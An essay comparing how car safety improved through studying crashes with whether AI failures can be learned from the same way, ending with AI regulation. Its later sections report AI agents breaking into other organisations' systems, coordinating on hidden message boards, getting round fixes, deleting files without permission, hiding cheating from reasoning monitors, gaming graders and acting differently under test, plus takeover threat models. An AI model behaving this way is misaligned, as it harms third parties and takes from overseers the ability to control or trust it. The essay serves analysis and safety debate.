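A single car can have an accident of this kind. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, a weak switch and a heavy key ring combined to disable the air bags in a way GM's staff hadn't foreseen. But the road network as a whole is loosely coupled, apart from the occasional pile-up, so a Cobalt that stalled in one state didn't affect Cobalts in another.

Failures that share a cause can also be independent in this sense. Takata put tens of millions of inflators with the same kind of flaw into American cars, but an inflator could burst only when its own car crashed. Investigators therefore saw the first deaths while nearly all the other inflators were still intact. If they had all gone off at once, the same defect would have caused a national disaster.

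### How many deaths does it take to measure an improvement?

Suppose researchers test a new steering column by comparing two groups of cars driven equally far, one with the old column and one with the new. Suppose also that the new column really cuts drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by 12 percent, about what NHTSA found.

If *N* drivers die in the older cars, about 0.88*N* will die in the newer ones, a difference of 0.12*N*. Both counts vary by chance, and the typical chance variation in the difference is the square root of their sum, √(1.88*N*). Researchers usually want no more than a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, which means the difference has to be 1.96 times the chance variation. They also want an 80 percent probability of detecting an effect that is there, known as 80 percent power, which raises the requirement to 2.8 times. So

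0.12*N* = 2.8 × √(1.88*N*), which gives *N* ≈ 1,000

If a device cuts driver deaths by 10 percent, researchers need about 1,000 deaths in the older cars and 900 in the newer ones to be reasonably confident in the result. If it halves deaths, they need about 50 in the older cars, and if it cuts them by 5 percent, they need about 6,000.

The United States could supply such numbers quickly. In 1975, according to Kahane, 31,361 people died in cars and light trucks. If a quarter of them were drivers in frontal crashes, and each model year made up a tenth of the cars on the road, each model year would account for almost 800 such deaths a year. At that rate, researchers would have their answer in about 16 months. Researchers in the Netherlands, where 661 people died on the roads in 2011, would have to wait decades or use another country's data.

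Crash studies don't cause the deaths in their data, and most of the victims would have died anyway. But it is uncomfortable that statisticians can measure a modest safety improvement only where many people die. Even in the United States, NHTSA's 2004 count of lives saved left out electronic stability control and curtain air bags, which were on sale by 2002, because too few cars with them had been in crashes.

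Investigators can often find a cause from far fewer deaths than they need to measure how much a remedy helps. The team in Ann Arbor studied only 78 dead drivers and saw that the steering column had moved back into many of them. NHTSA's investigators confirmed the danger of air bags by examining deaths individually. This may be why, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds, regulation has tended to work better for risks whose causes are well understood, even when the technology is new.

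### What a clean record can hide

Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about the history of design, thought failure was central to engineering. Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human* quotes him as saying that the first aim of design is "the obviation of failure". Engineers try to imagine how a thing could break so they can prevent it, and a real collapse shows them what they missed.

In a lecture reported by Northwestern University (2012), Petroski also imagined what would have happened if the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg. Every safe crossing would have strengthened the belief that it was unsinkable. Rival shipbuilders would have copied its flawed bulkheads and built larger, faster ships with fewer rivets and lifeboats. Eventually one of those ships would have hit an iceberg. Petroski said that a few decades of success, or even a few years, could wipe out a century of lessons.

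A technology that fails once in every 100 trials on average still has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. After 100 trials without a failure, an observer can be 95 percent sure only that the failure rate is below 3 percent.

Morone and Woodhouse describe the same difficulty with nuclear reactors. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents of all kinds each year, so a reactor with 200 people living within a mile could have at most one chance in 10,000 a year of an accident that killed one of them. An industry with 100 reactors would need hundreds of years of experience to show it had met the goal.

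Cars could never build such a misleading record, because people crashed them every day. A company could ignore the evidence and leave a bad design in use for years, as GM did with the ignition switch, but the evidence existed. Morone and Woodhouse note that cars kill many people in many independent accidents, while a serious reactor accident might kill many at once. The less often a technology fails in ordinary use, the less its operators can learn from that use about its worst possible accident.

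### Correcting a decision after making it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, used the car to illustrate his "dilemma of control". In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time people understood these effects, cars were everywhere, and change had become slow and expensive. He concluded that people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that with such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it does is small and easy to undo.

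Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that Collingridge also advised preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. A country with many small units has more ways to change course. Cars fit this advice. An owner can take a car to a dealer for an afternoon without disturbing anyone else, and a maker can change a steering column without redesigning the roads.

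Makers and regulators do much worse with the decision to build a society around cars. That decision included roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs, and each made the others harder to change. Nobody can recall a city's road plan the way a maker can recall a bad inflator. This is partly why carbon dioxide from cars is so much harder to deal with than doors that burst open.

Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct also costs money. Someone has to pay for monitoring, spare capacity and slower development, and early on nobody knows how bad a technology's mistakes will be, so nobody knows how much of this to buy. He thinks Collingridge can't both deny that people can predict a technology's consequences and tell them to pay in advance for protection against them. This is a fair objection to a rule that every technology should be easy to correct. Croy makes the more modest suggestion that,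 while people know little about a new technology, they should develop several versions and make sure at least some are easy to correct.

### Hazards that keep changing

The forces on an unbelted passenger in a 30-mph crash are the same today as they were in 1925, so a remedy that worked once keeps working. Kahane reports that when NHTSA re-evaluated seat belts, frontal air bags and stability control years later, their effectiveness had stayed quite stable. This gave regulators a lot of time to act. They took 28 years to get air bags into every new car, and air bags were still a good remedy when they finished.

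Unlike the forces in a car crash, insects adapt to the measures used against them. Morone and Woodhouse report that houseflies in Sweden were resistant to the insecticide DDT by 1946, two years after it went on sale there. By the mid-1970s, more than 300 pest species had become resistant to at least one pesticide. Chemists were learning, but a pesticide that had passed every test could stop working as pests became resistant to it.

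The people on the road did most of the adapting. Drivers knotted their belts to silence the buzzer, and some may have driven faster because they felt safer. Neither response came close to cancelling the benefit of belts.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

People might therefore want to forbid any new technology that doesn't meet the conditions. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought that such caution would kill people. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote to *American Scientist* days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what goes wrong. With fewer trials, people learn from fewer mistakes and leave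 more errors uncorrected.

Doing nothing is also risky, and its victims are harder to see. Contemporary Thinkers summarises one of Wildavsky's examples, in which a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers replace it with one that nobody knows much about. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that almost every increase in American wealth and industry from 1870 to 1970 came with greater safety from accidents and disease. If wealth protects people, rules that hold back growth lead to deaths even when each rule prevents a particular harm.

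The history of cars has good examples of the harm in demanding trial without error. The carmakers' committee that refused to endorse seat belts in 1955 made that demand of the industry's most useful safety device. Air bags are an even better example. By the end of 2008 they had saved roughly 95 people for each one they were known to have killed. A regulator who allowed only air bags that could never kill anyone would have caused far more deaths than he prevented.

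But most of the people air bags killed were children, who hadn't chosen the risk. Wildavsky himself wrote that what matters is who will bear which risks. His argument about wealth is also weaker than it looks, because the century he chose brought sewers, vaccines and safety laws as well as higher incomes, and the correlation can't separate their effects. Poor countries have far more road deaths per vehicle than rich ones, which fits his view, but rich countries also enforce more safety rules.

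In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought that learning to recover from errors, an ability he calls resilience, was usually better. In the 1979 letter he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted a variety of energy sources so that people could still respond if one failed. His case for trial and error therefore depends on some people surviving the error with enough resources to fix it.

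### Why a small chance of ruin is different

Taleb and colleagues deal with cases where that isn't so. They use the word "ruin" for a loss that nobody can recover from, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and can't go back to the table. If each trial carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each trial has a 1 percent chance of a loss, the chance of at least one loss in 100 trials is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Someone who keeps making a bet that may look reasonable each time will therefore probably lose at least once.

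| Chance of ruin per trial | After 10 trials | After 100 trials | After 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, but trial and error is meant to reduce it. If each trial halved the risk of the next one, starting at 1 percent, the total risk would never exceed about 2 percent, however many trials there were. So whether repeated trials end in ruin depends on whether people can learn how to avoid it before it happens. They can learn this from smaller failures that come first and have the same causes as the big one. Surviving isn't enough to teach them, since 100 trials in a row without ruin would be unsurprising even if each carried a 1 percent risk.

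Gradual engineering can tolerate an enormous number of deaths but not a small chance of a terminal disaster, because it depends on studying failures. Imagine a machine that has a 1 in 8,700 chance each year of killing every American and otherwise harms nobody. On average it would kill about 39,000 people a year, as many as died on the roads in 2024. Investigators can study about 36,000 fatal road crashes a year, and engineers can use what they learn to reduce the deaths. With the machine, there would be nothing to study until it had killed everyone who could study it. The chance of that happening within a century is about 1 percent.

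The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It classes a fatal car crash as terminal for one person. The driver can't learn from the crash, but researchers at Cornell and engineers at Ford could. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Bostrom lists car accidents among the hazards that people have learned to manage by trial and error, but says that with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its future potential, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors".

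The argument is weak on how to decide which technologies carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so any real chance of it outweighs any benefit. That rule doesn't help if both choices carry some chance of ruin. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a related difficulty, that people who refuse a dangerous technology also give up its potential benefits. If the technology could have prevented some other catastrophe, refusing it isn't the safe choice.

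Taleb and colleagues applied their rule to genetically modified crops but exempted small amounts of nuclear power. Farmers have kept planting the crops without a global disaster. The paper's answer is that surviving one turn of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. This is correct, but it makes the claim about crops very hard to test. An essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, rejects the whole idea, arguing that people are neither powerful enough to build something that could annihilate humanity nor too weak to recover from their errors. The past can't settle this either, because humanity has survived all its errors so far. Resolving the dispute requires evidence about the particular technology, such as how far its failures can spread and whether anything would stop them.

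### Failing cheaply

Engineers can see a design fail in tests before it kills anyone. GM threw out two steering columns in its workshop before it had one that worked, without putting a driver behind either. Harper's warning about radio knobs also came from experiments rather than crashes. Crash-test dummies let makers wreck a new model many times before anyone buys it.

Morone and Woodhouse found the same method in other fields. In the late nineteenth century, beekeepers complained that farmers' insecticides were killing their bees. Entomologists enclosed a tree and some bees in netting and sprayed the tree as usual, and most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. Pilots and air traffic controllers practise emergencies in simulators because learning from real ones would be too dangerous.

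For technologies that could do great harm, Morone and Woodhouse recommend artificially creating the conditions for trial and error. Their best example is the early work on recombinant DNA, in which scientists move genes from one organism to another. In the 1970s regulators banned the riskiest experiments and required containment for the rest. Researchers then deliberately tested some of the worst cases, and when the results were reassuring, regulators gradually relaxed the rules. This kept possible mistakes small while researchers learned how dangerous the work was. Morone and Woodhouse admit that this was the easiest of their cases, because the hazard was simpler to contain and test than the others.

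Failures in a test are useful only if they resemble failures on the road. Steering columns that passed the federal test often jammed in real crashes, and air bags that passed theirs killed children. In both cases, engineers learned from crash records that the test did not match what happened on the road. Crash tests are so useful today partly because people spent decades comparing them with real crashes and correcting them.

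Nobody can check a test in this way against a disaster that would leave no survivors. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They couldn't set off the bomb and correct the design afterward if it did, so they had to rely on theory and calculation. Bostrom counts this as the first existential risk that people created, even though physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

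## Do AI failures have the features that made car crashes instructive?

Like car crashes, most AI failures up to the end of 2026 did limited harm, and companies found and corrected many of them. But copies of an AI model can pass their mistakes to one another, training can teach a model to misbehave without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, and nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. People on both sides could accept all of this, since they disagree about whether small failures will teach engineers enough to handle systems that could do unlimited harm.

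### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best case for the comparison. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by an automation expert who had just served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser, describes a March 2023 crash in which a driverless taxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise traced the crash to software that had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected laser readings that showed its real position. Cruise changed the software in its whole fleet of 300 cars within days, while Takata's airbag recalls are still going on.

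Other faults were harder to explain. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints that two Tesla models braked hard for no obvious reason, and a year later the cause was still unknown. The IEEE Spectrum author concluded that AI failures are extremely hard to predict, because engineers can't model every situation in advance. Still, drivers noticed the braking and reported it, and a regulator counted the complaints.

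Waymo, Cruise's main rival, compared the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025 with human driving in the same places (Kusano et al., 2025). Its cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, including 96 percent fewer such crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The miles were too few to show whether the cars prevent deaths. At the average American rate for 2024, human driving would have led to 0.7 deaths over that distance, and confirming that robotaxis halve the rate would take a few billion miles.

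Cruise's worst crash was on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. But the taxi's cameras had recorded it, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. GM stopped funding the taxis that December.

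Engineers could see what had gone wrong in these crashes and fix every car at once. As with GM's ignition switch, the problem was that a company didn't tell regulators what it knew.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but says they will have to apply those lessons to a system more capable than any they have tested. If the lessons don't carry over, nobody will be left to correct them.

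*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares making AI safe to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but the tests only imitate the conditions in space, and nobody can reach the probe to repair it after launch. Experienced teams have lost probes this way.

LeCun replies that nobody would switch on a superintelligent system without testing it, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if a company tested a system for years, there would still be a first time it ran with the ability to escape. LeCun needs the stronger claim that by then engineers will have learned enough from machines that are only slightly weaker.

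In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to believe that AI failures have the features that made car crashes instructive. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform a society and still be "normal". They expect its effects to arrive slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, and because an AI system will have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, they imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

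This would catch a robot that misunderstands instructions. It helps less against a system that behaves well while people are deciding whether to trust it, though Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem too. It also assumes that AI systems have only the power people give them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to computers at Hugging Face. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but only "at first".

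Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, holds a position between the two. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world and given people practice. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that there will be a first critical try but argues that people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it.

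Gradual release is one way to get this practice, and OpenAI has reported a case where it worked. In 2026 the company let some of its staff use a model that could work on one task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the staff saw failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows each task from start to finish. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for taking the model offline. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day it worked out that its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems.

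In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that engineers will probably solve a problem if they can see it and keep trying, so most of the danger from AI lies in cases where that process fails. A system might take over too quickly for anyone to respond, or hide its faults. People might also not know what to look for, as doctors didn't with leaded petrol. Wentworth was particularly critical of training AI on human approval, because it rewards a system for hiding problems as well as for solving them.

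### Why the harm has been small

In early July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). These failures were much like car crashes in that they harmed the people involved, were obvious to them at once and threatened no one else.

OpenAI has since published a list of cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. The list had 19 entries by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. None of the cases caused nearly as much harm as a bad day of crashes on American roads.

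The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They were taking a test of hacking skills and were looking for the answers. Most of them already had the answer the test required, but they kept going for days, without improving their scores, because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it.

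A car's weight and speed limit the damage it can do. In this case the harm stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to get a better mark, and a system with the same access but a different aim could have done far more damage.

LeCun's view that such incidents are preventable has good support, though. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that many security experts thought basic controls would have stopped many of the incidents. The agents ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. When the company later tested a model with those protections, the model was more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems. This is evidence that ordinary engineering can prevent such incidents, as long as the precautions improve as fast as the models do.

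### Agents that learn from one another

When one Cobalt stalled, the other Cobalts on the road were no more likely to stall. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to work separately, but from May 2026 some of them left messages for one another on an internal service they all used to install software. When one agent found a way around a restriction, others could read about it and use it. The agents divided up the work, and some stopped reasoning about their own task and looked for whatever might help the group.

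Their failures also had a common cause. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the Hugging Face break-in. Agents rarely gave up on problems that seemed impossible, so many got stuck on the same tasks and looked for the same way around them.

Some agents read the messages, judged that the others were doing something wrong and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers, but did so when another agent told it to, as if that agent had the authority to approve it. This differs from drunk driving, where a driver may kill the people in another car but doesn't persuade them to drive drunk.

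Self-driving cars have had a mild version of the problem of many systems failing at once. An IEEE Spectrum article describes a traffic jam caused by 20 Cruise taxis that had all lost their connection to the company's control centre. Cars that depend on one control centre can all fail together, and so can copies of an AI model that share a flaw.

Identical copies of a model also make research much easier. Cornell had to wait for police in several states to fill in forms about wrecked cars. OpenAI could build a new test after the July break-in, run it on its models as often as it liked and measure how much each precaution helped. AI researchers can get a sample of thousands without anyone dying, which car researchers never could. The results are useful as long as a model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere.

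### When looking changes the evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator can read what a model was considering when it misbehaved. Crash investigators have no such record of a dead driver's thoughts. OpenAI used these records to find 27 cases in which a model in training had written notes telling its later self to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI had not been running its automated monitors on the tests involved in the July break-in. When it ran them on the agents' records afterward, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

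Reading a model's reasoning can expose a failure only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

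Studying how cars fail doesn't make the failures harder to see. Cornell's report on door latches, for example, didn't hide how latches break. Carmakers sometimes strengthened only the side of a car that IIHS tested, but anyone could discover this by crashing the other side. For AI, Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning usable as evidence, but developers then need another way to correct the faults they find in it.

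An AI failure that nobody notices can also make later failures more likely, whereas a faulty ignition switch could go unnoticed for years without making the next switch worse. Forlini quotes an essay by Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when an automated grader misses a cheat, it rewards the model for cheating, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found signs of this in its records of training a model that contributed to the one behind the July break-in. The model probed the limits of its environment more and more often, and the training reinforced the habit. On 6 October, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

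Tests may also fail to show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that the questions researchers write can be unrepresentative or "recognizable as tests". In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and to control their pollution fully only during it. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's cars did this by design, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

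Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, suggest studying how models behave in real conversations, which is rather like driving the diesels on the road. This would help with faults that show up in ordinary use, but it wouldn't reveal how a model would act in a rare situation where it could do serious damage.

Outside researchers depend largely on what AI companies publish about their own failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found 24 incidents in public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The public accounts often had too little detail to interpret easily. A catalogue like this is better evidence of which companies publish their failures than of which companies have them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers log what an agent did and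 which tools it used, and give the logs to investigators on request.

### Taking a model back

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, which is a more complete fix than any carmaker has had for a faulty car. After the July break-in, OpenAI locked away the weights (the trained parameters) of the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training. Companies can also undo mistakes before release. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had to rewind the training of its Mythos model after "a rather bad alignment mistake".

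Models with open weights are different, because anyone can copy them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has published the weights of its Kimi models. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, Moonshot could publish a safer version, but people could keep using the old one.

LeCun supports open models because more people can examine them and find their faults. He told TIME in 2023 that open models had been available for several years without the massive misuse that people predicted. This was a reasonable argument about the models of 2023, but it doesn't tell us much about models that can break into computers. Finding a fault also doesn't remove it. Honda couldn't get every car with a bad air bag inflator repaired, even though the owners had good reason to want the repair, whereas someone who downloads a model to commit crimes would rather keep the fault.

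Companies also have limited time to learn from closed models before open ones catch up. OpenAI's precautions protect people only from its own models, and it expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the current gap in cybersecurity. If that gap applies to the skills OpenAI's agents showed in July, people will be able to download a model with similar skills in early 2027. It may take longer, since OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

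### A repair that lasted less than a day

Car doors did not adapt when makers strengthened their latches, but AI agents can find ways around a fix. In early July 2026, the agents at OpenAI used the shared software service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route around its restrictions, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. By the end of 8 July, the day the team finished, the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

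OpenAI's team had closed the gaps it knew about, but the agents still faced the same unsolvable tasks and still didn't give up. They found ways around the fixes, much as houseflies became resistant to DDT, but in less than the two years the flies took. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which addresses the cause more directly. It also warns that future incidents may look different.

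Companies can make their responses faster too. OpenAI now has automated monitors that alert its staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. That is far quicker than any car recall. But Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the models' abilities had grown faster than the company expected, and that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to responsibly scale at maximum speed".

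### Who knew, and when

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people in charge of the response to the July break-in didn't know how significant this was. Similarly, some people at GM knew that the Cobalt's engine could stall while others were trying to work out why its air bags had failed.

Outsiders often learned of AI failures much later. In mid-October, OpenAI disclosed four cases from June, three of which it hadn't known about until August or September. In one of the four, an agent got past the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI didn't name, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader for that task didn't consistently mark this as wrong.

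OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

After this, OpenAI promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. The scheme is voluntary, so the company can still decide not to report something (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). An EU code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm of other kinds, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But those reports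 go to officials, not the public, and an agent that misbehaves without causing measurable harm doesn't clearly fit the code's categories. NHTSA's public crash database has a similar gap, because it includes only fatal crashes.

But OpenAI did more in response to the break-in than most carmakers did about seat belts. It paused some of its training, moved staff to work on security and alignment, and at the end of August was still holding back its largest planned training run. These steps delayed its work and cost it money, and no regulator had ordered them.

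### Would the practice carry over?

People can learn from AI failures today because they have been small and because developers can usually stop a model and run it again. Most of this depends on the models' limited abilities. A more capable system could do more harm with stolen access, might be better at telling a test from real use, and could find ways around a repair even faster than the agents did in July. If it could also prevent people from shutting it down, developers could no longer withdraw it.

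In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He also thinks people can learn from weaker systems, but the two views are consistent because people may not use what they learn. In 2022 he wrote that nothing would force developers to solve the alignment problem before pushing ahead, which he thought made the job much harder for institutions than for scientists.

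The evidence from 2026 fits that fairly well. OpenAI's researchers worked out in a few weeks why the agents had behaved as they did, much faster than anyone worked out the effects of leaded petrol. But the company had seen signs of the problem in May and kept running its tests until July.

LeCun can reply that these are failures of language models, which he considers the wrong route to human-level intelligence. In his conversation with Manyika, he said that current systems "don't come close" to animals at understanding the physical world and planning. If he is right, much of what engineers are learning now is about a design they will replace. They would have to study the new design's failures from the beginning, and LeCun's argument holds only if that design goes through a long series of weak versions first.

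Some lessons would carry over anyway. OpenAI's account of the July break-in describes an old program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished the race. That program wasn't a language model, but it cheated for much the same reason as the agents did in July. LeCun's design would also pursue an objective set by people, so engineers would have to watch for the same fault.

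## What would it take to regulate AI as cars are regulated?

Cars became safer in good part because of federal standards and state fines, so anyone who expects AI to follow the same course should expect it to have a regulator too. By the end of 2026, AI had at least a rough counterpart to most parts of the American system for regulating cars. The biggest missing part was a standard with a measured limit that a product either passes or fails.

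| Part of the system | Cars in the United States | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | Federal standards with numerical limits | A European duty to reduce serious risks, and state laws on disclosure, but no limits |
| Certification | The maker certifies that each car meets the standards | Companies publish their own safety frameworks and test summaries |
| Independent tests | NHTSA and IIHS buy cars and crash them | Assessors work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement |
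| Incident reporting | Makers report deaths and injuries to NHTSA | Some duties in Europe and a few states, and voluntary disclosure elsewhere |
| Public database | Every fatal crash since 1975 | Catalogues that rely on news stories and companies' own reports |
| Recalls | NHTSA can order them | The European Commission can ask for one, but nobody can retrieve downloaded copies |
| Liability | Victims sue, and courts have decades of precedent | Courts have only begun to hear cases |

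### Europe's law

The European Union's AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. Since August 2025 their makers have had to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the serious risks. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce this. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have independent experts evaluate a model, with access to its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power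 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission prefers to start with private discussions, and it may use its other powers if those aren't enough. Most of the large companies have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the law, though Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, refused. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the code is voluntary and that the Commission's guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. AI companies in Europe therefore have a broad legal duty to reduce risk, but the instructions for doing so are optional.

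The first test of these powers will probably concern the break-ins of 2026. In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the agents that had got into Hugging Face. It also questioned Anthropic about one of its Claude models, which had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt that the law covers them.

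### Research and applications

LeCun opposes rules that would hold back AI research and thinks governments should regulate the uses of AI instead. According to Digital Watch, he told Thompson in 2025 that people had been using chatbots for years and "not much bad things have happened because of them".

The history of cars gives some support for regulating AI products rather than the models behind them. NHTSA regulates the cars that GM sells, but GM's engineers could reject two steering columns in their workshop without asking anyone. One AI model can translate a letter or help a doctor read a scan, so regulators writing a rule for the model itself would have to guess which uses will matter.

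The failed steering columns stayed in the workshop, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers while the companies were still testing them. A rule that applied only from the point of sale would have missed both cases. In the 1970s, American regulators applied their rules on recombinant DNA to laboratories because accidents could happen there. LeCun blamed the July break-in on badly designed sandboxes, and regulating sandboxes would mean regulating research.

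### American rules

The United States has no federal law on advanced AI models, but California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, notes that California and New York already require developers to publish a summary of their tests, a framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and a report on each advanced model, called a system card. These laws require disclosure but don't set a level of safety that a model has to reach.

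In September 2026 the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with outside evaluators. The main proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set requirements for those evaluators and override state laws on advanced models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks had persuaded her.

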